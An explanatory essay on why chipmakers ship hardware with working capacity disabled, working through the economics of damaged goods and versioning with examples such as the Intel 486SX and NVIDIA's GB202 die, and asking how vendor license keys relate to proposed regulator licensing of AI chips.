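# Why Chipmakers Sell Hardware with Capacity Switched Off, and What It Means for Governance Licensing of AI Chips

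## What is dormant hardware capacity?

Dormant capacity is working circuitry that a manufacturer ships but leaves disabled. Chipmakers have done this for decades, usually so that they can sell one design at two or more prices, and at least one has later sold buyers a file that switches the disabled part on. Economists treat the practice as a form of price discrimination, which they have classified and debated since the 1920s. More recently, it has interested people who work on AI policy. Some of them want AI accelerators, the specialized data-center chips used to train and run AI models, to work only while a regulator approves, and a lock that a vendor already uses to collect payment looks like a natural place to start.

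### One die, two products

NVIDIA's flagship graphics chip of the Blackwell generation, the GB202, is a single die: one piece of silicon, cut from a larger wafer, that carries the complete circuit. It covers 750 square millimetres and holds 92.2 billion transistors. According to NVIDIA's description of the design, the full die has 192 processor blocks and 128 MB of cache, the fast memory that sits next to them. The GeForce RTX 5090, a card for gamers, uses this die with 170 blocks and 96 MB of cache switched on. It went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, as The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* reported. The RTX PRO 6000, for engineers and other professionals, uses the same die with 188 blocks and all of the cache. (The running text of NVIDIA's paper on the professional card has it using the full chip, but the specification table gives 188.)

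The owner of the gaming card therefore also owns 22 disabled processor blocks, about 11 percent of those on the die, and a disabled quarter of the cache. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the gaming card uses the same die as the professional card, with a few more blocks disabled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* lists a server edition of the professional card with the same 188 blocks, so the same die is used in both gaming PCs and data centers. The cards also differ in other ways, such as memory. The professional card has 96 GB and the gaming card has 32 GB, and the extra memory is a significant expense.

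A chipmaker can switch off part of a die in several ways. A fuse is a microscopic link on the die that the maker can burn once, electrically. The chip reads its fuses when it starts, and a burnt fuse can permanently disable a block. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the hardware from power-up. The maker can replace it, so a limit set in firmware can change after the sale. A cryptographic key is a long number used to lock or certify data. The vendor signs a file with a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. People also call the signed file a "key", and this is the kind of key a vendor sells.

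### Why part of a chip may be off

Chipmakers switch off some blocks because they don't work. Fabrication leaves flaws scattered across the wafer, and a large die tends to have more of them than a small one. Instead of throwing a flawed chip away, the maker can turn off the faulty blocks and sell the rest as a lesser product, as part of a sorting process called binning. Faulty blocks are not dormant capacity, because no key could make them work, but they make dormant capacity hard to spot from outside. All, some or none of the 22 idle blocks on a particular RTX 5090 might be faulty, and nobody can tell how many are by counting the blocks that run.

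Even a chip without defects may have to keep some of its circuits off to avoid overheating. As transistors shrank, the power each one used once fell roughly in proportion to its area. This is no longer true, so a modern chip can hold more circuitry than its cooling allows to run at full voltage at once. Engineers call the part that must stay unpowered "dark silicon". Despite the similar name, it differs from dormant capacity because the vendor isn't withholding anything. The buyer can already use all the circuits, though not at the same time, and paying the vendor wouldn't change that.

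Dormant capacity proper is working circuitry that the vendor has turned off. The textbook case is Intel's 486SX processor. Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Price Discrimination*, describe it as the more expensive 486DX with its math coprocessor, a unit for faster arithmetic, disabled. Buyers of the 486SX could not purchase a key to turn the coprocessor back on. Economists call such a product a damaged good, meaning a lower version that the firm makes by disabling or degrading the better one, with no saving in production cost. The term comes from Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996). The worse version can even cost more to make than the better one, as Hahn points out, because disabling something is an extra step.

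How hard it is to restore disabled capacity depends on how the manufacturer disabled it. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that could play discs in the European format, although Sharp sold it as a model that could not. Sharp had only hidden the necessary button on the remote control under a plastic cover, and enthusiasts who discovered this cut a hole in the cover. A blown fuse inside a die is much harder to bypass.

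A vendor can also deliberately disable a feature and sell a digital key that turns it on. This is license-gating, and Intel tried it on its Xeon server processors under the name On Demand. Customers could buy a one-time license that activated a feature, either at the factory or after purchase, or pay for metered use. The features were mostly accelerators, units that speed up one kind of job, such as compression or moving data. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand*, a manual for the server maker's customers, describes a routine procedure. To turn the features on, an administrator reads each processor's identification number, downloads an activation key from Lenovo's website and uploads it through the server's management page. Tying the key to a processor's number presumably stops a customer from unlocking two processors with one purchase.

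Intel's staff presented the scheme as a service to customers. In HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, argued that buyers often do not know on the first day whether their software will use an accelerator, and that the scheme lets them "not pay for something you're not going to use". He has a point, since tuning software for a particular accelerator takes time, but this is the seller's account. Intel has already paid to put the circuitry on the die, whether or not the customer ever activates it, and somebody's payments have to cover that cost. The scheme also seems to be over, though the evidence, while consistent, is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* infers this from missing documentation and a software repository that Intel archived in November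 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Granite Rapids processors do not include On Demand.

Finally, a seller may disable nothing and limit the buyer by contract instead. *Price Discrimination* (Varian, 1987), a survey of the economic literature, mentions computer makers that sold complete machines to students and schools at a discount, under an agreement that restricted resale. Unlike a fuse, a contract term adds nothing to the cost of the hardware, but the seller has to detect any breach and respond to it.

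### Costs, market power and the three degrees of price discrimination

The difference between fixed and marginal costs helps explain why a firm might sell a disabled chip. Fixed costs, such as the large cost of designing a chip, stay the same however many units the firm sells. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $400 million on a design and $300 on making each chip, and sells a million chips. At a price of $300, it would never recover the design cost. It has to average $700 a chip to break even.

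Suppose the firm charges $1,000 per chip. A buyer who would pay only $600 goes without, although a sale at $600 would bring in $300 more than the chip costs to make. Cutting the price to $600 for everyone would win that buyer but give up $400 in revenue on each of the million chips the firm already sells. Varian makes the general point that whenever price exceeds marginal cost, someone is willing to pay more than an extra unit costs to produce, and a price cut for that person alone will probably be profitable even when a cut for everyone would not.

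The calculation changes if the firm cannot get enough chips made. Another customer would then have paid $1,000 for each chip that goes to the $600 buyer. That $1,000 is the chip's opportunity cost, which is what it would have earned in its best alternative use, so selling it for $600 leaves the firm $400 worse off.

Price discrimination means charging buyers different margins according to what they are willing to pay. Different prices alone do not prove it, because the goods may differ in cost. In his survey, Varian therefore uses the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller price-discriminates when similar goods sell at prices in different ratios to their marginal costs. Stigler's example was a book sold at $15 in hardcover and $5 in paperback, where the difference in binding cost is too small to explain the gap. The two NVIDIA cards are a less clear case than the book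 or the 486SX because the professional card has three times the memory.

The British economist Arthur Pigou introduced the standard classification of price discrimination in 1920, dividing it into three degrees. Ellison warns students that "the names are not helpful," but economists still use them.

- **First degree:** each buyer pays an individual price, ideally the most that this buyer would pay. Sellers rarely know that figure. Haggling over the sale of an aircraft is an attempt to find it.
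- **Second degree:** everyone sees the same menu of versions or quantities, and prices differ with what people pick. Airlines, for example, have offered a cheaper fare to passengers who stay over a Saturday night, which suits holidaymakers and puts off business travelers who want to be home for the weekend.
- **Third degree:** the price depends on membership of a group that the seller can observe, as with student discounts.

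In Varian's 1987 survey, Pigou's second-degree price discrimination concerned quantities, and the usual example was a bulk discount. The category now also includes product versions, and Varian (2018), in *Differential pricing and welfare*, calls the whole category "versioning". Dormant capacity belongs in this category. A chipmaker cannot see how much a given customer would pay, so it offers a full and a reduced version and lets each customer choose, which economists call self-selection.

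According to Varian's survey, a firm can charge customers different prices only if it has some market power, can sort its customers, and can stop those who buy at a low price from reselling to those who would have paid more. Disabling part of a chip helps with both sorting customers and limiting resale. An RTX 5090 has 170 working blocks, and reselling it does not turn it into a professional card. A student discount on a complete computer has no such protection, so the seller uses a contract to limit resale.

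The last condition is market power, the ability to keep a price above marginal cost without losing customers to a rival. A damaged good cannot last without it. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, whose chip costs $300 to make, sells a full version for $1,000 and a reduced one, from the same die, for $600. A rival that can make an identical chip can sell the full version for $600, since leaving everything switched on costs nothing extra. It then takes the first firm's customers for both products, because nobody has a reason to buy the reduced version when the full one sells at the same price. McAfee also concludes that a competitive market would offer only the better version, because disabling saves no cost, and so treats a discounted worse version as a definite sign of price discrimination. A competitive market would still sell chips with real defects, though, since leaving everything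 switched on does not make a broken block work.

### Licenses from a regulator

A governance license is a key that lets a chip operate only while a regulator, or someone acting for one, approves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip that would check for an up-to-date license and block the chip if there were none. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, and could refuse if, for example, the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement. Renewal would not have to involve a permanent network connection; under offline licensing, it would arrive as a signed file, good for a limited amount of use. An export license, by contrast, is legal permission to ship a chip abroad, and cannot switch the chip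 off once it has arrived. CNAS suggests linking the two through firmware updates that would give exported chips an early form of operating license tied to the terms of the export license.

The report likens such a license to the product keys that unlock proprietary software, and notes that some commercial hardware is already licensed this way. Intel's activation keys are clearly similar. But a vendor makes money by issuing keys and loses a sale with every refusal, while a regulator's license works only if someone is prepared to refuse it. Do the two kinds of license support each other, with commercial interest paying for the locks or getting buyers used to them, or does the vendor's incentive to sell keys conflict with the regulator's need to withhold them?

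## Why sell a worse version of a chip already made?

A chipmaker can make more money by selling a damaged good if the cheaper version attracts people who would not have paid full price, while everyone else keeps buying the better one. Keeping those full-price buyers is the difficult part, because the seller has to make the cheaper version bad enough that they choose not to buy it.

### Third class without a roof

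Jules Dupuit, a French engineer and economist, thought that the railway companies of his day made third class worse on purpose. Some carried third-class passengers in open carriages with wooden benches. Dupuit thought they left out the roof and upholstery to stop passengers who could afford second class from traveling third, not to save the few thousand francs these would have cost. The company hits the poor, he wrote, "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich." *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) quotes the passage from Ekelund's *Price Discrimination and Product Differentiation in Economic Theory* (1970). The encyclopedia entry *Dupuit, Jules* dates his first essay on the usefulness of public works to 1844 and a longer one on tolls to 1849.

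Railways had the same cost structure as chipmakers. Odlyzko (2003), in *Privacy, Economics, and Price Discrimination on the Internet*, points out that their fixed costs were very high and their marginal costs low, which gave them a strong reason to charge each passenger as much as that passenger would bear. He is less sure than Dupuit that anyone planned this. In his view, the managers who set freight rates did what seemed best for their companies and were not aiming to price-discriminate. Whatever the company intended, passengers willing to pay to avoid a wooden bench do so, and those who can't pay more still buy a seat on it.

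### A slowed printer and a disabled coprocessor

One modern case that Deneckere and McAfee made famous is IBM's LaserPrinter E, a cheaper version of its LaserPrinter introduced in 1990. It printed five pages a minute instead of ten. *PC Magazine* discovered that the two machines were identical except for some extra circuitry in the cheaper one. According to Varian, this circuitry inserted wait states, pauses in which the printer does nothing. IBM was therefore paying for extra parts to make its printer slower. An office where people queue at the printer would pay a good deal for the missing speed, while someone who prints a few letters a week would hardly notice the difference.

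The launch report in Tech Monitor gives a price of $1,500 and lists the same graphics and paper handling for both models. It says the slower printer used a five-page engine from another manufacturer, Okidata, which contradicts the claim that the two machines were identical. But the report also says the printer could be converted to a ten-page model, which fits better with one machine and a removable speed limit than with two different engines.

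Intel's 486SX, a 486DX with its math coprocessor disabled, is the closest precedent for today's chips. In May 1991, Tredennick (1991), writing in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, counted three products that Intel made from essentially the same die. The 486DX cost $588 and the 486SX $258. The third, the 487SX, cost $799 and was an upgrade for 486SX owners who later wanted the coprocessor. It was a complete 486 that, once installed, did all the work while the original processor shut off. Computer makers nonetheless presented it as an add-on. IBM (1991), announcing a new PC that October, offered the 487SX as an optional coprocessor.

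Buying the 486SX and then the upgrade cost $1,057, which was $469 more than buying the 486DX. Tredennick called the scheme "blatantly avaricious" and wondered whether Intel had finally gone too far. A later commenter on a copy of the item noted that the 486SX was a big success. Intel had a reason to charge at least $330 for the upgrade. At any lower price, the 486SX and the upgrade together would have cost less than the 486DX, and buyers who wanted the coprocessor would have bought them instead. This doesn't explain why Intel charged $799.

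The 486SX was probably a damaged good and not a product of binning, although many people believed for years that Intel made it from 486DX chips with faulty coprocessors. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* points out that Intel began shipping the 486DX in volume in late 1989 but introduced the 486SX only in mid-1991, so it had no 486SX to sell when defects would have been most common. In the comments, a man who identifies himself as Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the 486SX says that the coprocessor was disabled by a bond wire, one of the fine wires that connect a die to its package. He says that Intel never tested the coprocessors in these chips and that its yields, the share of chips that worked, were excellent. He describes the motive as "price segmentation", prompted mainly by competition from AMD. The 486SX let Intel compete at the cheap end of the market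 without cutting the price of its best processor.

This is one person's recollection, posted many years later, but it fits the physical evidence. The early 486SX had the same size die as the 486DX, and the two reported different model numbers to software, which suggests that Intel decided which chips would be which model before it knew about any defects. If nobody tested the coprocessors, the 486SX fits the textbook case of damaged goods slightly less well, because a few coprocessors presumably did not work and skipping the test must have saved Intel a little money. Later versions of the 486SX left out the coprocessor and had a visibly smaller die, so they were cheaper chips rather than damaged goods.

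Software makers did the same thing with the same component. Varian mentions that the student version of Mathematica, a program for symbolic and numerical mathematics, once disabled the use of the coprocessor and so ran much more slowly. It sold for a little over $100, while the professional version sold for more than $500.

Deliberate degradation is harder for outsiders to detect in a service than in a printer or a chip, which they can open. Consultants had told McAfee that Federal Express held back second-day packages so that customers who wanted speed would not choose the cheaper service and hope for early delivery. In March 2006 he tested this by sending a next-day and a second-day package from Pasadena to each of four addresses. Three second-day packages sat in the Los Angeles facility for a day and then traveled as fast as the next-day ones. The fourth, which had only two miles to go,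 arrived a day early. The sample was small, and McAfee calls the results mixed.

### Choosing the qualities

According to McAfee, the first economists to analyze formally a seller who can offer several qualities were Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*. Their seller knows how many buyers of each kind there are but cannot recognize them, and so posts a single menu of qualities and prices. Each buyer has a taste for quality, θ, and values an item of quality q at θ × q. Suppose there are two kinds of buyer, with tastes θ₁ and θ₂, where θ₂ is the higher. The seller can charge the θ₁ buyers the full value of the low-quality item, θ₁q₁. It cannot charge the θ₂ buyers the full value of the high-quality item, because they could buy the low-quality one and come out ahead by (θ₂ − θ₁)q₁. The highest price they will accept for the better item is therefore

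P₂ = θ₂q₂ − (θ₂ − θ₁)q₁.

The amount subtracted falls when q₁ falls. By making the low-quality item worse, the seller can charge more for the other one.

Suppose one buyer has a taste of 3, another has a taste of 4, and an item of quality q costs q²/2 to make. A seller who could recognize the buyers would give them qualities of 3 and 4, because any more quality would cost more to add than it was worth to them. A seller who cannot recognize them can offer the same qualities at prices of 9 and 13, for a profit of 9.5. If it then cuts the low quality from 3 to 2, the prices become 6 and 14. Profit falls by 0.5 on the cheap item and rises by 1 on the expensive one, for a total of 10. The buyer with the higher taste still gets a quality of 4. Mussa and Rosen found that the size of the cut depends on how many buyers of each kind there are. The cut is small when there are many low-taste buyers,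 and if there are very few, the seller may earn more by not serving them.

In this model the worse item is also cheaper to make, which is not true of a chip with a block switched off. The difference matters because, as McAfee observes, a seller whose buyers had the tastes Mussa and Rosen assumed would never gain by offering a worse version that cost the same to make. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024), in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, rework the model for sellers who "invest, then damage", paying once to develop the best version and then copying and degrading it at no cost. They find that such a monopolist sells some buyers a degraded product, although it would cost nothing to give them the best one, and also invests too little in the best one. Their model is meant for software and information, and it only partly fits chips, because the design is a one-time expense but every die costs money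 to make.

### Setting the two prices

*Versioning* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) gives a simple numerical example about information that customers can get immediately or after a delay. The same numbers work for a chip sold in a full and a reduced version. There are 100 possible buyers, divided into high buyers, who would pay more, and low buyers, who would pay less. For now, we assume that an extra chip costs nothing to make.

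| | High buyers | Low buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the full version | $100 | $50 |
| Value of the reduced version | $40 | $30 |
| Number of buyers | 40 | 60 |

If the seller offers only the full version, it can charge $50 and sell to everyone, taking in $5,000, or charge $100 and sell only to the high buyers, taking in $4,000. It would choose $50. If it could recognize the high buyers, it could charge them $100 and everyone else $50, and take in $7,000, the most that all the buyers together would pay.

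Without one, it might try to sell the full version at $100 and the reduced version at $30, so that each kind of buyer pays the full value of the version intended for them. But a high buyer gains nothing by paying $100 for something worth $100, and gains $10 by paying $30 for the reduced version, which is worth $40 to them. All the high buyers would therefore take the reduced version, and the seller would collect $30 from each of 100 people, far less than it could have collected with a single price.

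To keep the high buyers, the seller has to leave them at least the $10 that they could get by taking the cheap version. If p is the price of the full version, this means

100 − p ≥ 40 − 30, so p ≤ 90.

At $90, a high buyer is indifferent between the two versions, and a slightly lower price would make them prefer the full one. Low buyers won't pay $90 for the full version because it is worth only $50 to them, but they are just willing to buy the reduced one at $30. The seller earns 40 × $90 from the high buyers and 60 × $30 from the low buyers, for a total of $5,400. This is more than the $5,000 from a single price, but well short of $7,000.

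The $10 that the seller gives up on each full version is the difference between what the reduced version is worth to a high buyer ($40) and its price ($30). If high buyers found the reduced version nearly useless, the seller would not need to discount the full one. McAfee describes the ideal worse version as one that keeps its value for low buyers and has little extra value for high ones. The 486SX came fairly close to this ideal. According to OS/2 Museum, people who used spreadsheets or design software benefited from a coprocessor, but most other programs of the time did not use one.

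It also helps that high buyers in the table would pay $60 extra for the full version and low buyers only $20. Real sellers have to find out whether their customers differ in this way. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) treats this as something to estimate from data, namely how far the people who value a product most are also those who would pay most to upgrade.

How much buyers value a version can depend on what else is on sale, which the two-version calculation ignores. Varian reports an experiment by the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which 43 percent of one group chose a Panasonic microwave oven at $179.99 over an Emerson at $109.99. When another group could also choose a better Panasonic at $199.99, 60 percent chose the $179.99 model, apparently because it now looked like the compromise. A seller could therefore gain from adding a third version even if few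 people buy it.

### Who gains

Now suppose, as an illustration, that the table's buyer numbers are reversed, with 60 high buyers and 40 low ones, and the valuations stay the same. A single price of $50 still brings in $5,000, but a price of $100 now brings in $6,000, so a seller with only one version would charge $100 and ignore the low buyers. Offering both versions, at $90 and $30, earns 60 × $90 plus 40 × $30, or $6,600.

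| | 40 high, 60 low | 60 high, 40 low |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $50 | $100 |
| Revenue with one version | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Revenue with two versions | $5,400 | $6,600 |
| Change for each high buyer | −$40 | +$10 |
| Change for each low buyer | $0 | $0 |
| Change for seller and buyers together | −$1,200 | +$1,200 |

The seller profits from the reduced version in both markets and charges the same two prices, but high buyers lose $40 each in one market and gain $10 each in the other because they would have paid different prices without it. Where low buyers are the majority, the seller would have kept the price at $50 to include them. The reduced version lets the seller serve low buyers separately and charge high buyers $90. Where high buyers are the majority, they would have paid $100, but the seller now has to charge them $10 less to keep them from buying the reduced version.

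Low buyers gain nothing in either market, because they always pay exactly what their purchase is worth to them, but the chips they get explain the bottom row. With 60 low buyers, each would have had the full version, worth $50, and instead gets one worth $30, a loss of $20 each, or $1,200 in total. With 40, each would have had nothing and instead gets a chip worth $30, which adds $1,200.

In *Policy*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) show the same reversal with a gossip newsletter. Impatient readers would pay $20 for the Wednesday edition and $5 for a delayed Friday one, while patient readers would pay $6 and $5. With 100 impatient and 1,000 patient readers, the best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600. Selling both editions brings in $7,000, but the 1,000 patient readers now get the news on Friday instead of Wednesday, which is worth $1 less to each of them. With 1,000 impatient and 100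 patient readers, adding the Friday edition raises revenue from $20,000 to $20,500 and leaves nobody worse off. Shapiro and Varian conclude that the main question is whether such a scheme serves people who would otherwise have gone without. They add that if the newsletter cost $20,100 to produce in the second case, it would not exist without the Friday edition. A chip with a large design cost could be in the same position, although sellers also have an incentive to claim this to defend their prices. Deneckere and McAfee had already pointed out that damaging a product can leave everybody better off.

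In the chip example, the reduced version pays only within a certain range. With h high buyers out of 100, two versions earn 90h + 30(100 − h), or 3,000 + 60h. This is more than the $5,000 from selling to everyone at $50 if h is at least 34, and more than the 100h from selling only to high buyers if h is at most 74. High buyers lose from the reduced version when there are between 34 and 49 of them and gain when there are between 51 and 74. (At 50, the two single prices earn the same.)

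The seller can also adjust how bad the reduced version is. Suppose that disabling a little more lowers its value from $40 to $35 for high buyers and from $30 to $28 for low ones. The reduced version now sells for $28, and the discount on the full version shrinks from $10 to $7, so the full version sells for $93. With 60 high buyers, revenue rises from $6,600 to $6,700. With only 40, it stays at $5,400, because the extra $3 from each of the 40 high buyers offsets the $2 lost on each of the 60 low ones. This is Mussa and Rosen's result again, in a case where the worse version costs no less to make. Varian accordingly advises manufacturers to design the product for the top of the market first and then remove features for everyone else.

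### When each chip costs money

The example so far has assumed that an extra chip costs nothing to make. An extra copy of software costs almost nothing, but every chip uses part of a wafer, and a packaged chip also needs testing. If each chip costs c dollars, whichever version it becomes, then selling both versions in the illustrative market of 60 high and 40 low buyers means making 100 chips, for a profit of 6,600 − 100c. Selling only the full version at $100 means making 60 chips, for a profit of 6,000 − 60c. Selling both earns 600 − 40c more, so the reduced version raises profit only if c is below $15.

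Above that point, the seller turns away people who would pay more than a chip costs the seller. At a cost of $20 per chip, the seller would make $10 on each of the 40 low buyers, or $400 in total, but would have to give each of the 60 high buyers a $10 discount, which would cost $600.

The general rule is that the margin earned on low buyers must exceed the discount conceded to high buyers. In symbols, a seller who would otherwise serve only high buyers gains from adding a reduced version if

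n_L × (r − c) > n_H × d,

where n_L and n_H are the numbers of low and high buyers, r is the price of the reduced version, c is what it costs to make, and d is the discount on the full version. In the example this is 40 × (30 − c) > 60 × 10, which again gives c < 15. McAfee later worked out an exact condition for any spread of buyers.

A seller might instead start by serving everyone at $50. With 40 high and 60 low buyers, it makes 100 chips whether or not it disables any, so the unit cost doesn't affect the choice. If it disables some, high buyers pay $90 and low buyers pay $30. The seller gains $40 on each high buyer, or $1,600 in total, and loses $20 on each low buyer, or $1,200 in total, which leaves it $400 better off.

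But a higher unit cost can move a market from this second situation to the first, and so change who benefits. Suppose each chip in that market costs $20 to make. A single price of $50 yields a profit of $3,000, and a single price of $100 yields $3,200. Without a reduced version, the seller would therefore charge $100 and drop the low buyers. Selling both versions yields $3,400. High buyers each gain $10 from the introduction of the reduced version, whereas they each lost $40 from it when chips were free to make.

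A seller can improve the left side of the rule by making the reduced version cheaper to produce, as Intel eventually did when it removed the coprocessor from the 486SX die. A shortage has the opposite effect, because c must then include the chip's opportunity cost.

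## When does disabling features pay, and who gains?

Disabling part of a product raises profit if it removes a larger share of the product's value for people who would pay a lot than for people who would pay little. In 2007, McAfee derived an exact test of this for markets where buyers' valuations are spread over a range instead of falling into two groups. The seller gains when a product passes the test, but buyers may gain or lose.

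### McAfee's test

In McAfee's model, a buyer who values the full version at v values the damaged one at λ(v). Both versions cost c to make, and each buyer wants at most one unit. Someone with a higher v also values the damaged version more, but the extra is never greater than the difference in v. Whether a damaged good pays depends on the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c).

The top line is the most the seller could earn by selling this buyer the damaged version, and the bottom line is the most it could earn by selling them the full one. If the ratio rises with v, or is the same for everyone, the seller does best with the full version alone. Let p be the best price for a seller with only one version. If the ratio is falling at p, two versions are more profitable. In symbols, that means

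λ(p) − c > λ′(p) × (p − c),

where λ′(p) is how much the value of the damaged version rises when v rises by a dollar.

The condition comes from comparing two ways of winning a few more buyers. The seller could cut its single price by a dollar. Each new buyer would bring in p − c, but every existing buyer would pay a dollar less, and at the best single price these two effects cancel out. Or it could reach the same new buyers with a damaged version. Each would then bring in only λ(p) − c, but the seller would have to cut the full price by only λ′(p) dollars to keep its existing buyers. The damaged version wins if what it earns from a new buyer, compared with p − c, is more than λ′(p). The number of buyers at each valuation matters only through p. (In a market with just two kinds of buyer, their numbers matter directly, because a small price cut wins nobody new.)

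Selling a damaged version never raises profit if every buyer values it at the same fraction of the full one. The full version can be treated as the damaged one plus an upgrade. If production is free and every buyer values the damaged version at 60 percent of the full one, they value the upgrade at 40 percent. If the best price for the full version attracts half the buyers, the best prices for the damaged version and the upgrade attract the same half, because the three valuations differ only in scale. Everyone who buys the damaged version at those prices therefore buys the upgrade too, and nobody buys the damaged version alone. Production costs make selling it even less worthwhile, because the seller incurs the whole cost in making the damaged version and none in adding the upgrade.

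A restriction that lowers the product's value by the same dollar amount for every buyer also fails. Losing $100 of value matters much more to someone who values the product at $200 than to someone who values it at $1,000, so the restriction drives away the buyers the seller was trying to attract.

For the seller, the ideal restriction makes the product much less useful to buyers who value the full version highly, without harming those who value it less. McAfee shows that if the first group then values the damaged version no more than the second group does, the seller earns as much profit as if it knew which group each buyer belonged to.

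Some real products fit this theory better than others. McAfee thinks Windows XP came close to fitting it, because the Home edition left out features that companies needed and most households did not, such as remote control of a PC and support for networked disks. He concedes that the theory is "not very helpful" for Office 2003, because the cheapest retail version included PowerPoint, which is mainly a business program, and left out Publisher, which families might have used for school notices.

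### A worked example

Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, c is 0, and λ(v) = v − v²/2. A buyer with a v of 0.2 values the damaged version at 90 percent of the full product, while a buyer with a v of 1 values it at only half. The best single price is 0.50. At that price, λ(p) is 0.375 and λ′(p) × p is only 0.25, so the damaged version passes the test.

The upgrade from the damaged to the full version is worth v²/2. If the seller prices the upgrade so that all buyers with v above x take it, the seller earns (1 − x) × x²/2, which is largest when x is two-thirds and the upgrade price is 0.222. Selling the damaged version to all buyers with v above y earns (1 − y) × (y − y²/2), which is largest when y is about 0.423 and the price is 0.333. The full version therefore costs 0.556, the sum of the two unrounded prices.

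The last column of the table shows the same buyers facing an ideal restriction, which leaves the product's value unchanged for anyone with a v of up to one-third and caps it at one-third for everyone else. Consumer surplus is what buyers' purchases are worth to them minus what they pay, and total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit.

| | One version | Two versions | Two versions, ideal restriction |
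|---|---|---|---|
| Price of full version | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| Price of damaged version | – | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Share of people who buy | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| Profit | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Total welfare | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.389 |

With the ordinary restriction, profit rises by about 7 percent and consumer surplus falls by 14 percent. People with a v above 0.667 still buy the full version and pay 0.056 more for it. Those between 0.577 and 0.667 switch to the damaged version, and the lower price doesn't make up for what they lose. Those between 0.423 and 0.577 gain, and half of them previously bought nothing. Total welfare hardly changes because the new buyers get products worth 0.027 to them, while everyone who moved from the full version to the damaged one loses a combined 0.029 in value. The ideal restriction raises total welfare, but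 profit rises by more than total welfare does, and consumer surplus falls by more than half.

In this example, the seller drops the damaged version once a unit costs a third of what the keenest buyer would pay. Below that point, cost changes both prices, but the people above two-thirds always buy the full version. McAfee found that, in general, cost doesn't affect who buys the full version when the seller offers both.

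### When everyone gains

Economists call a change that helps somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Deneckere and McAfee showed that introducing a damaged good can be one. Whether it is one depends on the price of the full version. If that price stays the same or falls, every buyer can still have what they had before for no more money, and anyone who switches to the damaged version does so because they prefer it. If the price rises, people who keep buying the full version lose. In the worked example, the price rises at every production cost low enough for the damaged version to be sold.

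Hahn (2002), in *Damaged Durable Goods*, sets out the conditions for a market with high and low buyers. First, the seller must be ignoring the low buyers when it has only one version. If production is free, this happens when high buyers' share of the market is greater than v_L/v_H, the low buyers' valuation of the full version divided by the high buyers'. Second, selling to low buyers must be worth the discount to high ones, which requires that share to be smaller than the same ratio for the damaged version, u_L/u_H. So the share of high buyers, μ, has to satisfy

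v_L/v_H < μ < u_L/u_H.

In the earlier example with 100 buyers, these limits are 50 and 75 percent, and between them high buyers gained and low buyers lost nothing. If damage reduces the product's value by the same proportion for both groups, the two limits coincide and no market falls between them.

Hahn considers these conditions stringent. He reports that Deneckere and McAfee recognized that their condition for profit fails under many common assumptions about buyers, and he suspects that price discrimination alone cannot explain why damaged goods are so common. The welfare result reverses if the seller would have served everyone anyway, as in the earlier market with 40 high buyers.

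Even if a damaged version brings in new buyers, society may not gain. Schmalensee (1981) and Varian (1985) showed that third-degree price discrimination can raise total welfare only if total output rises. In McAfee's model, output always rises when a seller profitably adds a damaged good, yet welfare fell slightly in the worked example because some of the units were worse. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026), which builds on Schmalensee and Varian, gives regulators a way to bound the change in consumer welfare without first estimating demand. A similar method for damaged goods would be useful, but this one is for third-degree discrimination, where the seller doesn't have to steer anyone toward a worse product.

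Chips also last for years, which gives sellers another reason to damage them. Once a seller has supplied the high buyers, it is tempted to cut the price for everyone else, and buyers who expect this will wait. Selling a damaged version at the outset takes the low buyers out of the later market, so high buyers have no price cut to wait for. Hahn finds that this can make damage profitable even when it fails McAfee's test, but that the damage is also more likely to reduce welfare. For example, suppose a chip lasts two years and low buyers value the full version at $50 a year and the damaged one at $20. They would get $50 of use by waiting a year for the full version, but only $40 by buying the damaged one now.

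*Damaged Durable Goods, Upgrades, and the Coase Conjecture* finds that damaging a good commits the seller to its later prices only if existing owners cannot upgrade later. A burnt fuse would meet that condition because the damage is permanent, but license-gating would not, because the seller could always offer existing owners the key at a lower price.

### Two other forms of the test

Anderson and Dana (2009), in *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?*, extended the result beyond damaged goods. They define surplus as what a buyer would pay minus what the product costs to make. Price discrimination is profitable if and only if an upgrade increases surplus by a larger percentage for buyers who would pay more. In the worked example, going from the damaged to the full version increases surplus by 33 percent for a buyer with a v of 0.5 and by 100 percent for a buyer with a v of 1. The same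 condition applies to coupons, discounts for booking early, and goods that become cheaper over time.

It also helps explain why many firms sell only one version, although Mussa and Rosen's monopolist always sells several. In the 2005 draft of their paper, Anderson and Dana attribute the difference to limits on quality. Mussa and Rosen's seller can make a product as good as it likes for the buyers who value quality most. A real firm can't improve its best product at will, and it usually has many more ways to make that product worse than to make it better. A chipmaker is in this position once it has designed its die.

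Hemant Bhargava and Vidyanand Choudhary's *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* (2008) gives a form of the test that needs less information. It compares how many people would buy each version if the seller offered only that version, at its most profitable price. Versioning pays if the lower-quality version would attract more buyers. In the worked example, the lower-quality version would attract 58 percent of people and the full version 50 percent.

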